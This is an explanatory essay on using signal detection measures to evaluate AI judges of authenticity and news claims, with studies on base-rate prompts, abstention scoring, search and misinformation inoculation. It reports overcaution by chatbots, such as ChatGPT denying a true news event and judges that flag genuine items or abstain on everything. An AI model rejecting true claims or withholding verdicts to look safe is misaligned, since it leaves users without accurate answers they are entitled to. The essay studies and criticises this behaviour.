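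An authenticity judge that answers in one word is a simpler case, because it chooses between the same two words at every temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a chatbot gives the word "fake" a probability of 90% for fake items and 80% for genuine ones. Doubling the temperature replaces the odds with their square root, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. The chatbot then flags 75% of the fakes and 67% of the genuine items. Its c moves closer to zero, from −1.06 to −0.55, but its d′ falls from 0.44 to 0.24. The higher temperature makes the verdicts more random without changing which word is more probable, so it is better to keep the temperature fixed and adjust something else.

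### What calibration error leaves out

Developers often check a model's confidence with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. A low error means the model's stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right.

Calibration error, the gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy, doesn't measure how well the judge tells fakes from genuine items. On a test with equal numbers of both, a judge that flags everything with 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The measure also mixes ability with bias. Suppose a judge is 85% confident and right 85% of the time, so its error is zero. If its threshold shifts and its accuracy drops to 70% while its confidence stays the same, the error rises to 15 points. The error would also be 15 points if accuracy dropped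 to 70% because the judge became worse at recognizing fakes, but fixing that would take a better judge rather than a new threshold.

Cacioli illustrates this with two models, Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral. Llama had a slightly lower calibration error (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had a higher dₐ (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral was better at separating right answers from wrong ones and needed only a different criterion. Two other results weaken the example. Llama had the higher AUC (0.77 against 0.71), and Mistral's dₐ fell to about 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the confidence scores differently. The argument against relying on calibration error holds whichever model was better.

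### Rewording the question

Telling a chatbot to be more careful can weaken its discernment more than it moves its threshold. When Cacioli gave two of the models a cautious instruction, they refused 8% to 11% of the questions. The criterion moved by at most 0.11, while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. This was a side experiment on trivia, and larger models may follow such instructions better, but a tester shouldn't assume that the instruction changes only the threshold.

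Part of a judge's leaning can also be a preference for a particular word. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether using a tool was wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models said "yes" too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question for 16 of them, asking, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake. In four models, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for that preference.

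The same check works for authenticity. Suppose a judge has a c of +0.8 when asked "Is this image fake?" and −0.2 when asked "Is this image genuine?" The average, +0.3, estimates its real leaning towards "genuine", and half the difference, 0.5, is its preference for "no". Asking both questions and combining the answers would remove most of that preference.

Dong and colleagues also shifted five models towards "yes" by altering their internal activity. Across five tests, this lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-test combinations, mostly because those models already said "yes" too readily. When the researchers used 50 labeled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the shift, only one combination got worse. Fifty examples are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely, but they can prevent a correction in the wrong direction.

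### Telling the judge how common fakes are

A prompt can also state the base rate. Laubrock tried this in the main part of the study with six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each came in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which its developer turned into an assistant. The models judged whether short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries in German came from a person or an AI.

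Some prompts gave the share of AI-generated texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text, since the base-rate odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1. The table converts Laubrock's average shifts into such factors.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 | 42,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.6 | 56,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.5 | 520 |
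| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 220 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 | 39 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 3.2 | 3.4 |

On the logarithmic scale that Laubrock used, the base models shifted by 6% to 51% of the correct amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount. The post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general, which explains part of the overreaction. Naming the human share first in the sentence also reduced the factor for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 42,000 to about 270.

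Still, changing the stated base rate mainly moved the criterion. Raising the rate from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and by 1.19 on average across all 72. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates, so the criterion couldn't move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Swapping the order of the two possible answers changed sensitivity by a similar amount and also moved the criterion by 0.78.

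A newspaper that tells a chatbot "2% of these pictures are fake" therefore can't expect the chatbot to apply the right threshold. The newspaper can try telling it different percentages on labeled pictures and keep the one that gives the error rates it wants, even if that percentage isn't the true one.

### When discernment is below chance

These corrections all assume that the judge finds fakes at least somewhat more suspicious than genuine items. In Laubrock's study, that was often false. Probes trained on the models' internal activity separated AI texts from human ones well, but the models' own answers did not. The table shows d′ for three of the post-trained models.

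| | Chats | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.81 | +0.07 | +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.80 | −1.01 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.28 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Probes, median of all models | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

The models' d′ values come from word probabilities, because most models gave almost every text the same verdict. A negative d′ means the human texts generally raised more suspicion than the AI texts.

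Under the bell-curve model, no threshold can raise Qwen3's balanced accuracy above 50%, which it could reach by giving every text the same verdict. Its d′ is −1.01, so an even-handed threshold would flag 31% of the AI texts and 69% of the human ones. Lowering the threshold would flag more of both and raising it would flag fewer, but the false-alarm rate would always be higher than the hit rate.

Whether reversing a judge's verdicts would help depends on the material, because the direction of the error changes with it. On the newspaper segments, reversal would give Qwen3 a balanced accuracy of 69%. Reversing Gemma 3 12B's verdicts would improve its results on chats but worsen them on textbook summaries.

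The inverted judgments seem to come from relying on the wrong signs. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as marks of AI. But the AI messages in that collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, though the study doesn't test this.

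Larger models do much better on longer texts. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, typically 150 to 300 words long. The oldest models tended to call everything human, the next generation flagged too many human texts as AI, and most of the 2026 models made few errors of either kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.2% of the time. The human texts came from a public collection, so some models may have seen them in training. Because the direction of the bias changed between generations, a correction made for one model could make its successor worse.

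### Labeled examples and further training

Putting labeled examples in the prompt can move the threshold, improve discernment, or both. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, four worked examples raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 82%. The AUC hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from moving the threshold. In Laubrock's study, examples improved discernment: 16 of them reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped, and even with 16, the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 stayed below chance on the chats. The choice of examples can also change many verdicts, as it did in the portrait study.

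Training on labeled examples has larger effects. Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some runs, added about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. The table shows the resulting d′.

| Added to the conversations | New texts like the training news | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
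| Judgments with random labels | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Judgments with correct labels | +4.28 | +2.18 | +1.39 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the model an excellent judge of news, including newspaper segments from an AI that had written none of the training texts. The model was also decent at judging textbook summaries, but it did worse than guessing on the chats. The difference on the chats between training on correct labels and training on random ones was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.69, so its size is uncertain.

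Much of this is due to the chats. Ordinary classifiers trained on word frequencies in the same kind of news also ranked the chats backwards. The same features can suggest AI writing in a news article and human writing in a chat message. A developer who tested the trained model on news and textbooks would have seen only improvement, and might then have sold it to a platform full of short messages.

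### A procedure for correcting a judge

1. Collect a tuning set, a test set of the same kind of content and a second test set of a different kind that the judge will also meet. A judge of news articles might get chat messages for its second test. Keep all items from the same source in one set.
2. Measure d′ and c on both test sets before changing anything. Run the judge twice to see how much its answers vary without any change. If d′ is clearly negative on either set, don't try to fix that content with a threshold.
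3. Work out the target criterion from the base rate and the costs, and use the formulas for the hit rate and false-alarm rate to predict what a pure change of threshold would achieve. If those rates aren't good enough, look for a better judge.
4. Make the correction using only the tuning set. Choose a cut-off on a score or rating if the judge gives one. Otherwise try different stated base rates, wordings or examples, one at a time. Then fix the model version, the prompt, the order of the answers and the temperature.
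5. Measure d′ and c again on both test sets. If the correction has worked as intended, c is near its target and d′ is about the same as before. With 100 items of each kind, the estimate of d′ for the invented judge with 85 hits and 10 false alarms has a margin of error of about 0.45, which could hide the damage that the cautious instruction did. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 0.14.
6. If c is right for one kind of content and wrong for the other, choose a separate threshold for each. If d′ has dropped on one of them, undo the change there or stop using the judge for that content.

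## Scoring judges on claims they cannot check

Moving a threshold helps only if the judge has some evidence about the claim. A language model's training data end at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and without a web search the model can't check claims about later events. A surprising but true claim about such an event may look just as unlikely as a well-crafted false one. Claims about recent events are therefore a useful test for blanket scepticism, because a judge that rejects every unfamiliar claim will reject the true ones too.

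### "That didn't happen"

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired magazine asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes some of the answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. Accurate news reports were already online. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

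ChatGPT's answer was a false alarm, but it would have been correct if Wired had made the story up. A tester can check whether a judge distinguishes the two cases by pairing each surprising true story with an invented one of the same kind, such as the capture of a different president in the same week. The judge fails if it answers "that didn't happen" to both.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, instead attributes them to inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches the web. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

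Searching takes computing power and slows the answer down, so an automated system determines which questions need a search. Companies don't disclose how these systems work, and the systems can mistake a question about today's news for one that the training data can answer. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had marked the question as "likely fraud" and therefore gave it less computing power. If that is right, the fraud label may have prevented the search that would have shown the question was legitimate.

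Marcus suspects instead that OpenAI patched this particular mistake, which ChatGPT had stopped making within a couple of hours. A handful of questions can't settle which explanation is right or show how often such errors happen. Either way, the answer depended on more than the model's training, so a tester has to evaluate the whole product.

### Genuine news that looks invented

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested models on real and invented news that they couldn't look up. The 975 short passages were in groups of five, with four passages of genuine news from 2026 and one from an article an AI had made up. To confirm that the models didn't already know the news, the researchers first asked about some 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" every time. Four models then saw each passage on its own, with the date, and had to say whether it was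 fabricated.

The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the published percentages with the log-linear correction.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 3.01 | −1.30 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 2.72 | −1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 2.33 | −1.63 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 2.22 | −0.27 |

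Overall, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones. A test with only fabrications would have made them look almost perfect.

The models flagged fabricated articles and genuine news at different rates, which a judge with no discernment would not do. Zhang and Stadie therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the models can't tell the two apart when shown one article at a time. The larger problem for three of the four models is their threshold for calling a passage fake, which is even lower than Claude Opus 4.8's was on the portraits. GLM-5.3 Flash couldn't look anything up either, yet it flagged far fewer genuine passages, so a judge that doesn't know about recent events need not have such a low threshold.

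The d′ values are uncertain for the three models that missed nothing. By the rule of three, each could have a true miss rate of up to 1.5%, which would put their d′ between about 1.7 and 2.4.

A second test is further evidence that the models had some discernment. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under the bell-curve model, that accuracy requires a d′ of about 3. The models only had to find the most suspicious passage, so they did not need a threshold for how much suspicion was enough.

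Some of that discernment may have depended on differences in writing style, because an AI wrote all the fabricated articles and the genuine passages came from real news coverage. Having an AI rewrite the genuine passages too would show how much of it depended on style.

### Comparing claims from before and after the cutoff

Studies that compare models' results on claims from before and after the cutoff disagree about what happens.

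*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven language models did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. The correlation between verdicts and right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.41 to −0.02 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o also answered "unknown" to 29% of the newer claims, up from 8% of the older ones.

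Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite, with both GPT models more accurate on claims from after their cutoffs. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and GPT-3.5's from 66% to 80%. They suggest that the models may have judged claims by how plausible they sounded, or that OpenAI may have added newer information after the official cutoff.

Neither comparison separates true claims from false ones, so either can show higher accuracy for a judge that has become worse at telling them apart. The invented judge flags 85% of fakes and 10% of genuine items. If it flagged 95% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones after its cutoff, its d′ would fall from 2.32 to 1.39 and its c from +0.12 to −0.95. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 67.5%. But if 94% of the newer claims were false, its accuracy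 on them would be 92%, and it would seem to have improved.

That 94% comes from a real benchmark. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) reported separate scores for true and false claims. They used 25 of each for every year from 2013 to 2023, but 470 false claims and only 30 true ones for 2024. The small and medium-sized open models they tested scored much better on true claims from before 2024 than on true claims from 2024, but they scored better on false claims from 2024 than on earlier ones.

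This looks like blanket scepticism about recent events, but the score was F1, which depends on the mix of items. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones in both periods. The change in the mix alone would produce the same pattern:

| | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 (equal numbers) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2024 (30 true, 470 false) | 0.32 | 0.88 |

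The models may still have been more suspicious of newer claims, but these scores can't show it. Fontana and colleagues list the makeup of the dataset as a possible cause. Testers can address this by reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each period, with enough true claims in both. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so testers may have to take true ones from ordinary news reports.

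A claim's publication date is also a weak guide to whether the judge can check it. A judge doesn't need recent news, for example, to reject a claim that a vaccine contains a tracking chip. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could often settle newly published claims from older facts, alone or in combination. The briefing study, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), sorted 240 invented claims about events after GPT-4o mini's cutoff by how the model explained its verdicts. The model cited general knowledge for 122 of them.

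*LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates models' cutoffs, leaves out questions that general knowledge could answer and questions about scheduled events. Someone testing an authenticity judge can do the same, then ask the judge about each event with search switched off and drop any event it already knows. This filtering should cover both true and invented claims, since a judge could score well just by using general knowledge to reject absurd inventions.

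### How to score "unsure"

A judge that can't look up a claim can abstain, meaning it declines to call the claim true or false. Coverage is the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates on questions about events after the models' cutoffs ranged from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How abstentions are counted can change a ranking completely. Saju and colleagues asked five models, all now old, to label 61,514 claims as true or false, or to answer "no verdict". Their published accuracies must leave out the abstentions, because GPT-4o's accuracy (73.3%) and its share of "no verdict" answers (43%) add up to more than 100%. The other two score columns are new calculations from their figures, with each model's rank in brackets.

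| Model | Coverage | "Unsure" counts as wrong | "Unsure" left out | "Unsure" counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 41.8% (3) | 73.3% (1) | 84.8% (1) |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.4% | 57.9% (1) | 69.4% (2) | 74.5% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 57.2% (2) | 63.8% (3) | 67.6% (4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 40.6% (4) | 54.6% (4) | 66.2% (5) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.3% | 33.8% (5) | 53.4% (5) | 70.5% (3) |

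Mixtral rises from last place to third when abstentions count as right, although its verdicts were barely better than chance. If abstentions count as wrong, a judge with no idea scores better on average by guessing. Leaving abstentions out rewards a judge that answers only the easiest items, since one correct verdict and 61,513 abstentions would score 100%.

A better rule makes wrong verdicts cost more than abstentions. The judge gets +1 for a correct verdict, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its more likely verdict has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

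p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, the judge should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 points. At 60%, answering loses an average of 0.6 points, so the judge should abstain. With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so abstaining can be the better choice only if k is above 1.

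Under this rule with k = 3, all five models in the table score below zero. GPT-4o does best, at about −4 points per 100 claims. Its 73.3% accuracy is just short of the 75% needed to break even. GPT-3.5 scores −19 and Llama 3.1 70B −61. With k = 1, GPT-3.5 would come first, but GPT-4o overtakes it once k passes about 1.6. The prompts didn't mention any of these penalties. A tester who plans to use the rule should state it in the prompt so that each judge can abstain when it should.

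The penalties for the two errors can differ. Suppose a judge loses 9 points for flagging a genuine item and 3 for passing a fake. The judge should then flag an item if it is more than 90% likely to be fake, pass it if that likelihood is below 25%, and abstain in between. This suits a public labeling system, where a false accusation is hard to undo and a person can review the uncertain cases.

### Why a judge that always abstains must not win

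A judge that always abstains scores 0 under the rule with k = 3, which is higher than all five models. Such a judge gives the user no information, so 0 is also the score of having no judge at all. None of the five models should therefore be used where one wrong verdict cancels out three correct ones.

A benchmark can easily reward constant abstention by accident. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave models claims about news events, along with the evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. The right answer was "ambiguous" whenever the evidence wasn't yet sufficient. This is a fair way to reward caution, but it made "ambiguous" the right answer for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims at the earliest stage. A judge that always gave that answer would have been 84% accurate, while the best of the 18 models in the main test reached 83%.

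Xu and colleagues recognized the problem and also report the average F1 across the three answers. A judge that always answers "ambiguous" scores about 0.30 on that measure, while the best model scores 0.64. Comparing the stages also exposes such a judge, because "ambiguous" was right for only 34% of the claims three days after the event, and a judge that still gave that answer every time would fall far behind.

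A tester should therefore set a minimum coverage before the test, preferably based on how many abstentions people can handle. A judge with GPT-4o's coverage would leave 4,300 of 10,000 claims for staff to check.

Coverage should be reported separately for genuine and fake items, because a judge that often abstains on genuine items can still score well on the items it does judge. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 gave a verdict on 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 7 of the 20 true ones. It was right on 21 of those 25, or 84%, but it confirmed only three true headlines. Its "unsure" labels also misled some readers.

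The tester can also treat "unsure" as a middle rating between "genuine" and "fake", and calculate an AUC. ChatGPT 3.5's 40 answers give an AUC of 0.86, so it usually rated the false headlines as more suspicious than the true ones. A judge that always abstains gives every item the same rating and gets 0.5. This method assumes that "unsure" reflects a medium level of suspicion. If a chatbot refuses to discuss certain politicians, those refusals don't measure its suspicion of the claims, and the tester should count them separately.

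### Testing search as part of the judge

Search can let a judge check claims that it otherwise couldn't. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots five-option multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News reports for two weeks in February 2026. With search, the best four got more than 90% right. In a comparison with search switched off, accuracy dropped from 89–97% to 51–61%.

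Even without search, the chatbots scored far above the 20% expected from random guessing, although they couldn't have known the news. Another reason to include a no-search run in any test is that it shows how much of a judge's score comes from guessing what sounds plausible.

A tester should run every item under three settings:

| Setting | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Search off | How the judge treats claims it can't check |
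| Normal settings | What users get, including any failure to search |
| Search required | How well the judge finds and interprets evidence |

In the Maduro case, the judge would answer incorrectly under normal settings but correctly when required to search. The remedy is to make the product search more often, not to set a new threshold. If the answer is still wrong when search is required, the judge either found the wrong pages or misread the right ones. Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70% of errors to finding the wrong source or no relevant one. When the chatbots did find a correct source, they usually got the answer right.

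Judges need to be tested on every item in every setting, including the items they got right without search. To save money, Yang and colleagues retested GPT-4o with search only on the claims it had first misjudged, and it corrected 53% of them. Because they did not retest the claims it had judged correctly, they could not detect whether search introduced new errors. Some of the corrections might also have happened without search, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

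A judge that can search can still be too trusting. Suzgun and colleagues also put subtle false premises into some of their questions. Models that had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of these right, and the model that accepted the made-up detail most often did so 64% of the time. Accepting a false detail is the reverse of ChatGPT's error about Maduro. To turn this into a test of discernment, a tester would count how often each chatbot objects to false premises and to true ones.

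For each answer, the tester should record whether the judge searched, what it searched for, which pages it cited and when each page was published. Someone should then read a sample of the pages to see whether they support the verdict. Citations can reveal problems that an accuracy score doesn't explain. The chatbots in the BBC test did worst on Hindi questions, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English pages often gave different details from the Hindi reports behind the questions.

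The dates matter because a judge may find a published fact-check. Fontana and colleagues guarded against this by allowing only Google results from before each claim. For breaking news, this restriction also removes the evidence for true claims. Nobody had reported Maduro's capture before it happened, so a judge limited to earlier pages would find no more support for it than for an invented event. It is better to ask the judge while the news is fresh, let it read everything published up to that moment, and note which answers relied on a fact-check of the claim itself.

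Repeating the same questions later shows whether the judge responds to new evidence. A tester could ask it about the same true and invented claims an hour, a day and three days after each story appears. In the first hour, "I can't confirm this yet" may be the best answer to both. Once several reliable outlets have confirmed the true story, a judge that still abstains is too cautious, and one that still denies the story is ignoring the evidence. News outlets may never mention an invented story, so the judge has to decide how long a lack of coverage must last before it counts against the claim. That should depend on the claim, since the capture of a president would reach every major news site within hours, while a fire in a small town might never be reported outside it.

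## Checking whether a change sharpened the judge or made it more suspicious

Developers often try to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt, describing common tricks to it or training it further. If the new version catches more fakes, it may only have become more likely to label any item fake. A tester can check by running both versions on the same mix of genuine and fake items and reporting the change in discernment (d′) separately from the change in bias (c).

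Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1.5 and leans towards "genuine". The table shows three invented updates to it.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 50% | 7% | 72% | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| More suspicious, equally discerning | 77% | 23% | 77% | 1.5 | 0 |
| More suspicious, less discerning | 73% | 27% | 73% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Equally suspicious, more discerning | 60% | 4% | 78% | 2.0 | +0.75 |

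The last update would rank lowest on a test with only fakes, because it adds 10 points to the hit rate while the update that weakened the judge adds 23. Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it rises slightly for the weakened judge. That judge's old threshold was so lenient that moving it more than made up for the lost discernment. Deliberately shifting the threshold may be worthwhile even though it doesn't improve discernment.

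### Games that "inoculate" people against misinformation

Psychologists have been arguing about this problem in research on inoculating people, also called prebunking. Like a vaccine, inoculation exposes people to weak doses of manipulation so that they will resist stronger ones later. In the browser game Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes producing fake news and gathering followers with six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and trolling. A shorter game, Go Viral!, teaches three techniques common in falsehoods about Covid-19.

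Researchers tested the games by asking players to rate news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Players trusted the fake items less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games had made them better at spotting misinformation. But some studies left true news out of the main analysis. One from 2020 collected ratings of 18 fake items and three true ones, then reported only the ratings of the fakes. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies, of which only 12 reported how well people told credible items from false ones.

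In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five papers on the two games, this time including the true items. They calculated each player's AUC and a measure of bias that runs from −1 to 1. Higher bias values mean more reluctance to call news true, so the sign is the opposite of c's. The table shows some of the results. The 2021 figures for "after" average two later tests.

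| Game | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Tetris, 2020 (control) | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
| Tetris, 2021 (control) | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | +0.08 | +0.11 |

Control groups matter because scores can improve without training. In the 2021 study, the control group, who played Tetris, also became better at telling true news from false, probably because the last test used easier items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled all the studies and found that discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Bias towards "false" rose by 0.57 in the game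 groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

The largest study found better discrimination, but it used only two true items, one reporting that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and the other that Britain would leave the European Union. Players rated these an average of 6.1 out of 7 before the game, and no game was likely to make them doubt such well-known facts. The fakes were more obscure, so general suspicion could lower the fakes' ratings without lowering those of the true items. In the 2020 study, where the true items were about as obscure as the fakes, ratings of both fell.

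The games may have added suspicion by making players use the scale more strictly or by making all news look less true to them. True news also uses emotional language and polarizing claims, so a player who has learned to spot these techniques will find them in accurate stories as well. Most of the tests also contained far more fake items than true ones, and players may have noticed and adjusted. That can't be the whole explanation, because players also became more suspicious in the Go Viral! tests, which were evenly split.

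*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a separate experiment with the same pattern, more suspicion and little if any improvement in discrimination.

### Why a larger analysis found the opposite

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more inclined to call news false. One co-author, Sander van der Linden, had also worked on most of the papers in the earlier reanalysis.

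A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares many kinds of intervention at once, including pairs that no experiment tested against each other. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but not more discerning. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without changing the criterion.

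| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | Network meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 8 game groups and 5 control groups, 17,867 people | 33 experiments, 37,025 people | 30 experiments, 30,530 people |
| Interventions | Two games | Games and videos | Inoculation, media literacy, payments and others |
| Method | AUC and bias for each person, then average changes compared with controls | One hierarchical model of all the experiments | d′ and c for each person, then a network comparison |
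| Discrimination after inoculation | No significant gain over controls | Better | No gain |
| Readiness to call news false | Higher | No increase | Higher |

The preprint is the weakest evidence on inoculation, despite its size. According to the supporting information for *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main analysis had received inoculation alone, and 2,711 of the 30,530 in its extended one. Far more had received media-literacy training. The researchers also reduced rating scales to two categories, "true" and "false". On scales with a midpoint, they treated middle ratings as missing and excluded the people who gave them. Overall, they lost 28% of participants, and those excluded may well have been less sure than the rest.

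The other two analyses disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham estimated the games' advantage over controls at 0.08 standard deviations, but their published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so the games could still have produced a useful gain. Most of the Bad News tests had only two or three true items, which made each player's AUC a rough estimate and a real improvement harder to detect. A hierarchical model estimates individual and average performance together, so it can make better use of a few answers from each of many people. Simchon and colleagues also had twice as many participants.

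The disagreement about suspicion is harder to dismiss, since one analysis found a clear increase and the other found none. The mix of items could explain the difference. If the newer experiments used more true items, or true items with little emotional language, players would have had less reason to become suspicious of everything.

The choice of items could also have inflated the gain in discrimination. In most of the earlier studies, researchers wrote the fake items themselves to illustrate the techniques the game teaches. Someone who learns to spot those techniques will do well on such a test even if the techniques are a poor guide to falsehood elsewhere. Stafford raises a similar concern in *Helping people spot misinformation* about the 33 experiments, which all come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw such as unrealistic fakes, adding more of them doesn't remove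 it. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested Bad News on a larger set of items that had actually circulated online, the game changed neither discrimination nor bias.

Results outside that group's games are mixed. Bad News clearly improved discrimination in an Indian study, but the study had no control group and used different items before and after the game. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one kind of inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements that argue for delaying climate action, with no comparable effect on how they judged true statements. This is the pattern we would expect from a sharper judge, but the analysis was exploratory.

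Inoculation probably improves discrimination slightly on items like those in the experiments. It is much less certain that the gain carries over to ordinary news. Simchon and colleagues' data are public, so someone could check whether the results depend on the share of true items and on how often those items use the same techniques as the fakes.

### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

Stafford cites another experiment, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), as independent evidence that inoculation adds only suspicion. But that experiment tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation games. Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a mock Facebook page with two posts, then asked them to rate the accuracy of several true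 and false claims.

Each intervention had two versions. The fact-check emphasized either the person who made the claim or the claim itself, and the tips were about spotting either fake news or bias. The news coverage either mentioned that misinformation is less widespread than people think or left that out. The table shows the changes relative to a control group, in points on the rating scale. A dash means that the paper reports no significant effect.

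| | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check of a person | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check of a claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips on fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on bias | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
| Coverage with context | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |
| Coverage without context | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |

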